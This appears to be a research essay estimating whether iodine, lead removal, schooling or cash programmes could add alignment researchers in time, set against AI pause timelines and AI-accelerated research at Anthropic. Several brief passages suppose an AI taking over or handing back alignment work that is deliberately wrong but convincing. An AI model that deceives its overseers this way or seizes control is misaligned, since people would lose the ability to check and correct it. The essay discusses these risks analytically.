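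The draft SAFE AI Act goes further and would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Kokotajlo, who testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He says China's progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China.

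The two governments have begun to talk. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes the meeting in Shenzhen in November, after which Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. None of these measures would delay AI by decades. The talks might lead to a treaty that would, although even under Plan A, which depends on an American president with unusual foresight, the proposed delay is only ten years.

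### The delay that children would need

The necessary delay depends on when AI would have arrived without it. The table uses three dates: 2030, as in *AI 2040*; 2038, Toby Ord's median for transformative AI; and 2050, the expert panel's median for AGI at limited cost. The first number in each cell is the delay needed for the group to reach age 27. The second adds ten years for them to do research, which is half the time amplified people have in Benson-Tilsen's model.

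| Arrival without a pause | Born in 2028 | Aged 10 in 2027 | Aged 15 in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 years; 35 with research | 14 years; 24 with research | 9 years; 19 with research |
| 2038 | 17 years; 27 with research | 6 years; 16 with research | 1 year; 11 with research |
| 2050 | 5 years; 15 with research | None; 4 with research | None; none with research |

If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a pause would have to last about 25 years for a new iodine programme to produce its first ordinary researchers, and about 35 years for them to have had much time to work. A 17-year delay would be enough for the few who start research at 19. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2038, Plan A's ten-year delay would move it to 2048, when children born in 2028 would be 20.

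Older children need a much shorter delay. With Plan A's delay to 2040, someone who is 15 in 2027 would be 28 and might have worked on alignment for a year, while someone who is 10 would be 23. An agreement is also more likely to last until they are old enough to contribute. If it began in 2029 and failed at the rate Plan A predicts, it would have about a 52% chance of lasting until the fifteen-year-olds turned 27 and a 37% chance for the ten-year-olds, compared with 18% for newborns. But iodine supplementation and lead removal would mostly come too late for these older children, so a ten-year pause mainly strengthens the case for a talent search among teenagers.

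## How many more researchers better childhoods would produce

If transformative AI comes late enough, or a halt lasts long enough, for children born in 2028 to reach working age first, the value of a childhood programme depends on how many additional alignment researchers it produces. A programme can raise average scores and still add very few researchers, because the best-studied interventions mostly help children who start well below average.

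### Iodine and lead

Feyrer and colleagues did not have each recruit's test score, so they inferred the 15-point gain in the most iodine-deficient quarter of Americans from who was assigned to the Air Forces. The army tended to send its higher scorers there, and men from iodine-poor places got in more often if they were born after iodisation. This method gives little information about men at the very top of the scale.

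A second study, *When It Rains It Pours* by Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, compared the incomes of people exposed to iodised salt before birth with those of slightly older people who were not, in states where iodine deficiency had been common and states where it had been rare. Iodine raised income by 11%, mainly through better outcomes for young women. The army's records were about men, so the two studies together suggest that both sexes gained.

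Much of today's deficiency is milder, and the evidence for treating it is weaker. In the main trial, 832 mildly deficient pregnant women in Bangalore and Bangkok received either 200 micrograms of iodine a day or a placebo. At age five or six, the children in the iodine group scored 0.7 points lower on verbal IQ and 1.6 points lower on performance (non-verbal) IQ. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the 95% confidence intervals include gains of at most 1.5 points in verbal IQ and 1.3 in performance IQ. Verhagen, Gowachirapant and colleagues (2020), in *Iodine Supplementation in Mildly Iodine-Deficient Pregnant Women*, analysed the Thai women separately because they had been more deficient at the start, and again found no benefit to the children.

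The trial's IQ analysis was small, with only 313 children, and the women joined late, at nearly 11 weeks of pregnancy on average, when most of the crucial first three months had passed. Iodised salt would have reached them earlier. Ma and Brough (2025), in *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes*, conclude that the effect of mild deficiency is still unclear. Observational studies link it to lower IQ and poorer reading, but mothers who take in little iodine may differ from other mothers in ways that also affect their children. Ma and Brough warn that too much iodine may also harm the child. A Swedish trial is testing a lower dose, and CenterWatch's *Swedish Iodine in Pregnancy and Development in Children (SWIDDICH) Study* still listed it as active in August 2025.

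Iodine may also help somewhat after birth. *Association of Mild-to-Moderate Iodine Deficiency With Thyroid Function* cites two randomised trials, in Albania and New Zealand, in which supplements improved the cognition of deficient schoolchildren. *Diet and the Developing Brain*, a review of research on adolescents, found higher non-verbal IQ in three of four iodine studies, but no improvement in memory or attention. In one of the three, some control children had apparently also received iodine, and in others the groups may have differed from the start.

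The gain from reducing lead exposure is the damage a child avoids. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven long-running studies covering 1,333 children. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre went with a loss of nearly 4 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of about 2 more, so the first few micrograms appear to do the most harm. The studies were observational, and although the researchers adjusted for the mother's IQ and the quality of the home, some bias may remain. The loss seems to last into adulthood. Among people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972–73, each extra 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at age 11 went with 1.6 fewer IQ points at age 38.

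Leaded petrol exposed rich and poor children in Dunedin alike, so removing it helped children at every level of ability. Stripping lead paint from old American houses today helps far fewer children, since the average American child's blood lead is now below 1 microgram per decilitre.

### Preschool and cash

The Abecedarian Project is the best-known test of intensive early education. Starting in 1971 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, it randomly assigned 111 infants from poor families, nearly all of them African American, to full-day educational care until age five or to a control group. At age three, the children in the programme scored well over 10 IQ points higher than the control group. By 21, the gap was between 4 and 5 points, and the programme group had an average IQ of about 90.

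Other benefits held up better. *Adult outcomes as a function of an early childhood educational program* (Campbell, Pungello and colleagues, 2012) followed up 101 of the participants at age 30. Those who had been in the programme had completed significantly more years of education, but there was no clear difference in income relative to needs or in crime. According to FPG Child Development Institute's *Follow-Up Studies*, men from the programme had less high blood pressure in their mid-thirties. Virginia Tech (2017) reported that the programme group, by then in their forties, were more likely to have full-time jobs and got on better with their parents. With only about 50 people in each group, any one of these results could be quite inaccurate, but the pattern still suggests that a preschool can change a person's life without having much lasting effect on their IQ.

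Giving poor families money has so far done less for test scores. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on Baby's First Years, a trial with 1,000 mothers living below the poverty line in four American metropolitan areas. From shortly after birth, 400 mothers received $333 a month and 600 received $20. By the time the children were four, each mother in the first group had received about $16,000, but their children did no better than the others on language, executive function (skills such as switching between rules), behaviour, early literacy or a test of visual reasoning. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* also found no effect on the trial's main measure of brain activity.

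The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD, or 3 points on the IQ scale, but could easily have missed an effect of 1 point. Noble and colleagues note that the pandemic fell between the children's first and third birthdays, when government payments to both groups may have made the extra money matter less. The mothers who received more money spent more on books and toys and more time reading to their children, so a benefit might still appear at school. Results are somewhat better in poorer countries. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* found small but statistically significant gains in cognition and language after an average of 3.6 years. Payments that made up a larger share of the family's income improved cognition more.

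### Longer schooling

The most durable gains come from keeping older children in school. *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, by Brinch and Galloway, studies a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities introduced the reform in different years between 1955 and 1972, so Brinch and Galloway could compare those that had just adopted it with those that had not. They used scores from army tests, which nearly all young men took at about 19, for 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958.

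The reform raised the average score by 0.60 points and average schooling by 0.163 years, which works out to 3.7 points for each extra year. The average gain was much smaller than 3.7 points because most of the boys would have stayed in school anyway. The 3.7 figure also assumes that the reform worked only by adding time in school, but the reform also standardised the curriculum. When Brinch and Galloway repeated the analysis as if the reform had come two years earlier or later, the effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that these places were simply improving faster than others.

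Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. The effect of an extra year depended on how researchers had measured it:

- 1.2 points in studies that followed people over time and adjusted for an earlier test;
- 2.1 points in studies of reforms like Norway's;
- 5.2 points in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school.

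Ritchie and Tucker-Drob are cautious about the last figure because they found no study that checked whether those gains lasted into adulthood. In the studies of reforms, the effect was no smaller at age 71 than at 18. They contrast this with preschool programmes, whose effects tend to fade by early adulthood. They suggest the effect of education lasts because people with more of it go on to more complex jobs, which keep their minds in practice.

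Nobody knows how much of the gain from schooling is in general ability. Most of the studies tested particular skills, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of none that had tested whether the extra points themselves improve people's work or health. Teaching teenagers to do well on reasoning problems may or may not make them better at original research.

### Where on the curve the gain falls

If scores follow a bell curve, the share of a group that scores above 145 depends only on the group's mean and SD:

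share above 145 = 1 − Φ((145 − mean) / SD)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations (SDs) above its mean. In a population with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, 0.135% of people score above 145, which is three SDs above the mean. If everyone gains 3 points, which few people would notice in themselves, 145 is 2.8 SDs above the new mean, and the share scoring higher nearly doubles to 0.256%.

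Now suppose that only a deprived tenth of the population gains the 3 points, and that this tenth starts with a mean of 90. For them, 145 is 55 points above the mean, or 3.67 SDs, and 0.0123% score higher. After the gain it is 52 points above, or 3.47 SDs, and the share is 0.0264%. The number of very high scorers in the group has more than doubled, but there were hardly any to begin with. Across the whole population the share rises by

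0.1 × (0.0264% − 0.0123%) ≈ 0.0014%

which is about 1% of the original 0.135%. The second programme adds a tenth as many IQ points as the first, and about one eighty-sixth as many people above 145.

Salt iodisation lies between these two cases. Suppose that before iodisation, three-quarters of Americans had a mean IQ of 100 and the most deficient quarter had a mean of 85. The share of the population above 145 was then 0.75 × 0.135% + 0.25 × 0.0032%, or 0.102%. Raising the deficient quarter's mean by 15 points brings the share to 0.135%, an increase of about a third, which is a lot for one cheap measure. But the same total gain, spread evenly over a population with a mean of 100, would give each person 3.75 points and more than double the share above 145.

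### From one birth cohort to alignment research

About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about 4,860 of them will score above 145. Raising every child's IQ by three points would add about 4,340 to that group, and raising only the most deprived tenth by the same amount would add 51.

Only a small share of them would go into alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's question about being the 3,000th person to work on AI safety implies a field of roughly 3,000 people. Suppose 1,000 of them grew up in the United States and half of those score above 145, which is a guess and probably a generous one. The twenty birth cohorts now in their early twenties to early forties include roughly 100,000 Americans who score that high, so about 0.5% of them would be working in the field. The table also uses a low share of 0.1% and a high share of 5%. The high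 share would require a field about ten times as large, which would take 24 years to reach at 10% annual growth.

| Programme, for one US birth cohort | Extra people above 145 | Researchers if 0.1% enter | If 0.5% enter | If 5% enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points for everyone | 4,340 | 4 | 22 | 217 |
| 15 points for a quarter with a mean of 85 | 1,190 | 1 | 6 | 59 |
| 3 points for a tenth with a mean of 90 | 51 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

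No available programme would give the United States the gain in the first row. Americans already have iodised salt and unleaded petrol, and none of the other interventions raises the scores of a whole rich country by 3 points. The second row describes a gain the country has already had. A new American programme would belong in the third row, adding between a twentieth of a researcher and two or three researchers from each year's births.

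With the middle share, twenty years of such a programme would produce five alignment researchers, enlarging a field of 3,000 by about 0.17%. The illustrative figure used earlier to compare a childhood programme with strong amplification, a thousandth of the risk, is therefore about the right size and may be too high.

Paying the mothers of the poorest tenth of one year's newborns as much as Baby's First Years did would cost about $5.8 billion over four years. Even if the money raised the children's IQ by 3 points, which the trial gives no reason to expect, each extra alignment researcher would cost about $23 billion. Nobody proposes cash transfers for this purpose, and people who support them have other good reasons.

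### How far to trust these numbers

A bell curve fits the middle of the IQ distribution well but the tails less well. Test makers typically set their scales by testing a couple of thousand people. They would expect two or three of those people to score above 145, so beyond that point they are mostly extrapolating.

The count for a deprived group is even less certain, because it depends heavily on the group's SD, which the calculation assumed was 15. With an SD of 13, the three-point gain would add 7 people above 145 instead of 51, and with an SD of 17 it would add about 180. The count also depends on the assumed mean. Children in Baby's First Years scored roughly 0.2 to 0.5 SD below the national norms on vocabulary and executive function, which would be 3 to 7 points on the IQ scale. If the deprived tenth has a mean of 95, the programme adds about 157 people instead of 51. Using the middle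 share, that is still less than one alignment researcher a year.

A further assumption is that everyone in a group gains the same amount. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob describe two other possibilities for schooling. An extra year might help able or well-off children more, or it might help the weakest most. They cite one study that found some evidence for the second. If the weakest also gain most from better nutrition and less lead exposure, the figures for the upper tail are too high.

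Lowering the IQ cutoff from 145 to 130 shrinks the estimated gain from the universal programme and hardly changes the gain from the targeted one. The lower cutoff might be fairer, because IQ is a rough proxy for research ability and plenty of good researchers probably score below 145. Raising everyone's IQ by three points increases the number of people above 130 by 58%, while raising only the most deprived tenth by three points increases it by 1.3%. If the supply of researchers grows in proportion, a cohort that would have produced 24 alignment researchers gains 14 from the universal programme and about a third of a researcher from the targeted one.

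If alignment needs a few extraordinary minds, as Benson-Tilsen believes, a higher IQ threshold is more relevant. Raising everyone's IQ by three points would more than double the number of Americans above 160, from about 114 per birth cohort to 260. Gains among the deprived tenth would add about one such person a year. But estimates based on the bell curve are close to guesswork at that level.

### Able children in poorer countries

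Most of the world's deprived children live outside the United States, so an American cohort is a poor place to look for hidden talent. Suppose that 50 million of the roughly 130 million children born each year grow up in conditions that keep their mean IQ down to 90. On a bell curve, about 6,100 of them would score above 145, more than in the whole American cohort. Raising their mean by three points would add another 7,000. If 0.5% of those additional children went into alignment, the programme would produce 35 researchers a year, a serious contribution to a field of 3,000.

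Iodine deficiency and lead exposure are both widespread. Ma and Brough put the number of people affected by iodine deficiency disorders at 1.88 billion. They also cite a review of 61 studies, which estimated that 53% of pregnant women take in too little iodine. UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth estimated in 2020 that about 800 million children, one in three worldwide, had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. With so many children exposed, many of them would otherwise be among the ablest in their countries.

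However, the 53% overstates how many children would gain IQ, because it includes many women who are only mildly deficient, like the women in Bangalore and Bangkok whose children gained nothing measurable. The share was higher in Europe (69%) than in Asia (46%), so it is a poor guide to where children are losing 15 IQ points. The places most like iodine-poor America in 1920 are probably in Africa. Ma and Brough write that about 90% of African countries are at risk of deficiency but that data on pregnant women there are scarce.

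The figure of 35 researchers also assumes that an able child in a poor country is as likely to reach alignment research as an able American, which is plainly untrue at present. Someone has to teach the child mathematics, pay for a degree and tell them that the field exists. In a region with a mean IQ of 90, 123 of every million children born would score above 145. If one in twenty of those children gets a good scientific education, 6 will be able to do research. Raising everyone's IQ by 3 points would increase this to 13. Educating half of the able children without raising IQ would increase it to 61, and doing both would increase it to 132.

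In a region with severe iodine deficiency and a mean IQ of 85, a 15-point gain would matter more than expanding schooling, unlike the 3-point gain. Only 32 of the million people score above 145, and fewer than two of them get the necessary education. Educating half would raise that number to 16, while iodised salt that raised the mean to 100 would raise it to 67 with no change in schooling.

The cost per extra researcher also looks lowest here. A region with a million births a year might have 40 million inhabitants. Salt iodisation at five cents a head would cost $2 million a year and add about 66 very able and well-educated people to each year's births. If 0.5% of them went into alignment, an extra researcher would cost about $6 million. That is expensive, but several thousand times cheaper than the American cash programme, and the region's population would also be healthier. This depends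 on finding a region where the government has not already dealt with a deficiency that severe.

Evidence from rich countries also suggests that becoming a researcher takes more than ability. The Abecedarian children had lost most of their IQ advantage by age 21 but still stayed in education longer than the control group. Before the Norwegian reform, some rural pupils lived so far from an academic middle school that attending was often impractical, however able they were. Most of the mathematically gifted teenagers Park and colleagues followed did not earn a scientific doctorate.

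## Whether researchers born now would still be needed

Thirty-five extra researchers a year would not help alignment if the field no longer needed human researchers by the time they qualified. Premise 3 of the objection from time is that help that arrives after transformative AI is worth nothing. How true that is depends on what the AI has done before the help arrives.

### Three versions of the 2050s

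Children born in 2028 will turn 27 in 2055, and some may want to work on alignment. If a misaligned AI has taken over by then, they can contribute nothing. They could do more after a smaller catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone designed with an AI's help. Healthy and capable adults are useful in any recovery, and the survivors might care far more about AI safety than people do now.

If AI is safe and does most research, one more human researcher would add little. People would still have to decide what to use the AI for and keep watch on whoever controls it.

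The cohort brings the full benefit *B* if alignment is still unsolved and AI is still limited, either because important ideas were missing or because governments halted development.

The benefit when AI arrives before the researchers are ready, *b*, depends on both the catastrophe and the safe outcome. As a rough guide, suppose that such AI turns out well half the time and that an able cohort is then worth a twentieth of *B*. With a 28-year lag and an annual hazard of 5%, the chance that the researchers are ready in time contributes 24% of *B* and the late benefit adds less than 2%, so setting *b* to zero hardly matters. At a hazard of 20%, the chance of being ready in time contributes 0.2% and the late benefit 2.5%. Premise 3 is therefore least accurate for the people who are surest of premise 2, though on their forecasts the total is small whether or not *b* is set to zero.

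### How far AI already does AI research

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. For 11 weeks, its team studied Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The doubling of pace that prompted the AI Futures Project's November forecast comes from this study and applies to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.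 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

The size of the change is much less certain. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump with progress otherwise at the old pace, a reading that the released models alone would allow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which alignment research often lacks.

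Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI doing the research is plausibly the cause. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. METR suspects that Anthropic was late to notice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic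 risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change for the individual researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed, so their rate of improvement must rise by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. (That range follows if algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the progress.) Cotra rounds it to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

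rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9. The easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, and this brings Cotra's estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve.

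Kwa (2026) reached a lower figure with a different method. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If each line is worth as much as before, every model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling, and the result is only a lower bound, but nobody in this debate thinks the effect is negligible. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

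### A second deadline

Human researchers could therefore lose most of their value before transformative AI arrives. Call the wait until that happens *A*. If it ends *g* years before transformative AI does, then with a constant annual hazard *h*

P(*A* > *L*) = (1 − *h*)ᴸ⁺ᵍ

This second deadline lowers the children's chance as much as adding *g* years to the maturation lag would. With a lag of 28 years and a hazard of 5%, a one-year gap lowers the chance from 24% to 23%, and a six-year gap lowers it to 17%. Eli Lifland estimates that the time between an Automated Coder and AI able to take over is about one year in an all-out race and about six under Plan A. The second deadline therefore hardly matters in a race, because the first comes so soon after it.

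This question matters far more in a slowdown. Under Plan A, expert-level AIs could have been working on alignment for twenty years by the time children born in 2028 turned 27. If those AIs had still not solved it, it isn't clear what a few dozen more people would contribute. Only halting AI well short of expert level would delay both deadlines.

Alignment might be among the last fields to stop needing people, because nobody can check an AI's trustworthiness the way Lean checks a proof. If so, *A* is later for alignment researchers than for the people who build AI. It could even be later than transformative AI, which would make the second deadline irrelevant. A funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have taken over the work by 2055 should halve the value they place on future researchers, and one who thinks the chance is 90% should cut it to a tenth.

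### Handing unfinished research to AI

AI's progress may also make some slow research worth starting. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people can begin work they have no hope of finishing and let capable AI continue it. The AI will do better if someone has already defined the problem and identified promising approaches. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them, which humans might take decades to put to practical use.

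This argument supports starting research now, but not raising future researchers. If capable AI researchers appear in 2035, an unfinished theory will be of some use to them, but a child born in 2028 will be seven and will not have done any research.

Others doubted how much the hand-off is worth. Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on the safety of present systems. A mistaken theory could also entrench bad ideas. Even with that discount, the theory would keep a tenth of its value, which is more than a programme with a 28-year lag keeps at any annual hazard above about 8%.

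Nikola Jurkovic, replying to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, pointed out that AI will take up a line of research only if the people in charge of the AI want it to, so researchers should worry about their credibility with company leaders. The commenter johnswentworth answered that companies sell access to nearly their best models, so outsiders can direct the work themselves. Lucas Teixeira thought that outsiders would have too little computing power to compete. Later events have supported Teixeira's view. Companies now keep stronger models for internal use, and Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that they run them with about 10,000 times the computing power available to outsiders. Researchers whom the companies already know and trust have the best chance of a successful hand-off.

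### Work that people might keep

Someone objected in a reply to Nesov that the AI receiving the research may be misaligned. Its alignment work could be wrong but convincing, perhaps deliberately, so somebody has to check it. Jurkovic expects a period when AI agents are good at engineering but poor at managing research, and companies are eager to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of them. If AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, there will be ten times as much work to check.

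More able people ought to be better at checking AI systems, up to a point. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that ability is only part of the difficulty, because its experts saw extensive internal data and still found several plausible interpretations for much of it. A few extra IQ points might help a checker catch an error in work slightly beyond their own, but would make little difference against an AI far more capable than any person. The supervising jobs that Jurkovic describes also seem likely to appear within a few years and may be gone by the 2050s.

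Checking might last longer if AI develops in stages. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, noted that superintelligence could be a long way off even if early AGI comes soon, and that aligning early AGI may not solve the problem for superintelligence. People in 2055 could have safe, useful AI and still face a dangerous next step. That would be the best case for human researchers who arrive late, though they would share the work with AIs that had been doing it for decades.

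However good AI becomes, people should still decide who may control it and how to share what it produces. An AI can advise on those decisions, but if it also makes them, people have given up the control that alignment was supposed to protect. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that judgement and even values depend on difficult thinking, so greater ability should improve them. But a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* observed that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The commenter gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example and concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence. Money, interest and other people's expectations also explain some of this neglect, but it does suggest that higher IQs alone won't produce wiser decisions.

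An abler public could help without doing research, and would need less training. Children born in 2028 could vote in 2046, nine years before they reach 27, the typical age of a new alignment researcher. But the electorate would change slowly. If a programme began in 2027, only ten years' births from it would be adults by 2055. That is about one adult in six, assuming each year's births are the same size and most people live to about 80. The civil service would take longer to change, because senior officials are usually older than 27. If AI has already determined who holds power, abler voters may have little left to decide.

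### Which way a more able cohort would push

All of this assumes that raising people's cognitive ability makes AI safer. Benson-Tilsen lists reasons it might do the opposite, though he doesn't believe all of them, and most concern the people who build AI. Exploratory research into new kinds of AI would gain a lot from more able people, because it lacks hard ideas more than anything else. It suits people who like technical puzzles and working alone, and it needs so little equipment that governments can hardly regulate it. Large training runs depend less on new ideas, but the companies behind them offer money and status. Able people have kept joining those companies despite years of public warnings, and children who grow up hearing those warnings will probably get similar offers.

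On this account, safety would gain less than AI development. AI developers can see which ideas work and combine them. In alignment, the worst problems may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers can learn little about them from today's experiments, and a newcomer has to understand most of the known obstacles before contributing. The work also takes patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. Regulation depends largely on explaining the danger to people who are already adults and giving them time to act, and a childhood programme wouldn't speed that up. Benson-Tilsen adds that even an equal boost to both fields could be harmful, because if alignment isn't going to be solved in time anyway, speeding up both would only make the failure come sooner.

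Benson-Tilsen's main reply, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (written as tsvibt), is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as healing a patient through surgery takes more knowledge than cutting one open. Greater intelligence should therefore help difficult, beneficial projects more than destructive ones. Amplification might also reduce the pressure to gamble on AGI, and if everyone shared the added ability, it would strengthen the majority who want to restrain a reckless few. The people running AI companies might take more care if they were smart enough to see that they were in danger too. He also suspects that some gifted children end up building AI partly because school and other children treated them badly, and that a richer society might treat them better. He does not know whether this accounts for 4% of them or 40%.

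Many of these arguments do not apply to a small, broad rise in ability. Benson-Tilsen worries that enhancement could raise risk because the parents who choose it may be unusually reckless, the enhanced may form a tight and overconfident group, and countries may quarrel over the technology. But iodised salt reaches a whole region without anyone choosing it for a particular child, and the children who get it are no cleverer than ordinary children elsewhere. Salt also will not lower risk by creating people so obviously brilliant that AI researchers have to listen to them. The arguments that still apply are mostly that a more prosperous and competent society is generally beneficial and, against this, that able people tend to work where the money is.

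Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits most from extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from "somewhat-smart" ones. A bell curve can partly test this distinction. The table shows how much three programmes would increase the number of people above three cutoffs, using the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for the United States.

| Programme | Above 130 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
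|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points for everyone | +58% | +89% | +128% |
| 15 points for a quarter with a mean of 85 | +31% | +32% | +33% |
| 3 points for a tenth with a mean of 90 | +1.3% | +1.0% | +0.8% |

If builders have IQs above 130 and the best alignment researchers have IQs above 160, a gain for everyone would favour alignment. Ending severe iodine deficiency would be close to neutral, and helping only the most deprived tenth would very slightly favour the builders. The first row remains hypothetical for a rich country, and the estimates in the last column are very rough.

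Career choices probably matter more than these differences. Suppose, as a guess, that twenty able people build AI for each one who works on alignment. A programme that produced 35 alignment researchers a year would then also produce 700 builders. Each group would grow by about 1.2% a year, so the ratio between them would stay the same. A rise in ability that nobody steers towards alignment would probably have only a small effect on AI risk, and it is hard to be confident that the effect would be good.

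The risk and the benefit also tend to occur in the same futures, so a cohort that arrives in time to help with alignment could shorten the time left to finish it. If AI does most AI research by the 2050s, one more human building AI would add about as little as one more human working on alignment. If AI is still limited then, both would matter. AI might be limited because nobody has had the right ideas, and the new generation might supply them. If AI is limited by a halt instead, exploratory research on ordinary computers is the kind of work most likely to undermine the halt.

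## Moving already trained people into alignment research

If a country iodises its salt in 2027, the first alignment researchers to benefit will start work in about 2055. Premise 4 of the objection from time is that faster ways to add research capacity exist. The most obvious is talent redirection, which means moving educated people into alignment research from other work or study. A physicist or software engineer has already had the twenty years of schooling that a newborn still needs, but lacks knowledge of modern AI and a way into the field. Several programmes now offer both within one to two years.

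### From first contact to paid research

A particle physicist who first hears about alignment at the start of January 2026 and decides to try it might begin with the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a free course in London on training AI models, inspecting their inner workings and testing what they can do. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* gives the dates of the spring 2026 course, which included people from particle physics. The physicist might then do mentored research at MATS. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the dates of the next MATS round, and according to MATS's *Winter 2024* page, the extension usually starts about two weeks after the main programme.

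| Step | Dates | Months since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to ARENA | By 8 March 2026 | 2 |
| Receive an offer | 15 April 2026 | 3–4 |
| Take the course | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 5–6 |
| Apply to MATS | By 6 September 2026 | 8 |
| Do mentored research | 19 January to mid-April 2027 | 13–15 |
| Continue in the extension | Late April to October 2027, or to April 2028 | 16–22, or 16–28 |

The physicist would start earning a research stipend of $1,250 a week after about a year, and could look for a salaried job a few months later. Only 17 weeks of the first 15 months are spent in training. Most of the rest is spent waiting, because the programmes admit people a few times a year and take weeks or months to choose them. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced that MATS is moving to three rounds a year, which should shorten the wait.

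Established scientists may become alignment researchers sooner. In November, Anthropic (2026) invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and senior engineers to apply for paid research placements of six weeks to six months. Applicants need no background in machine learning. Anthropic notes that many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists.

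### What the programmes cost and achieve

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes Anthropic's fellowship for newcomers. ARENA does not state its cost per participant, but Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million to ARENA. If that paid for three courses of 28 people, each place cost about $12,000.

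| Programme | Intake | Length | Money per participant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, spring 2026 | 26 finished, out of 571 applicants | 5 weeks | About $12,000, inferred | ARENA 8.0 Impact Report; Open Philanthropy |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120, out of 2,200 applicants | 12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months | $40,800 | MATS; Kidd |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants | 4 months | Stipend of $3,850 a week | Built In; cleverhack |
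| Anthropic Residency | Not announced | 6 weeks to 6 months | Pay of $350,000–500,000 a year, pro rata | Anthropic |
| MATS Residency | Up to 30 a year | 6–24 months | Salary of $155,000–285,000 a year | cleverhack |

Some grants let scientists move into alignment research without changing employer. ELLIS reports that Schmidt Sciences gave AI2050 fellowships to 28 researchers in 2026. These fellowships cover any work that might help AI benefit society, so only some of the money goes to alignment.

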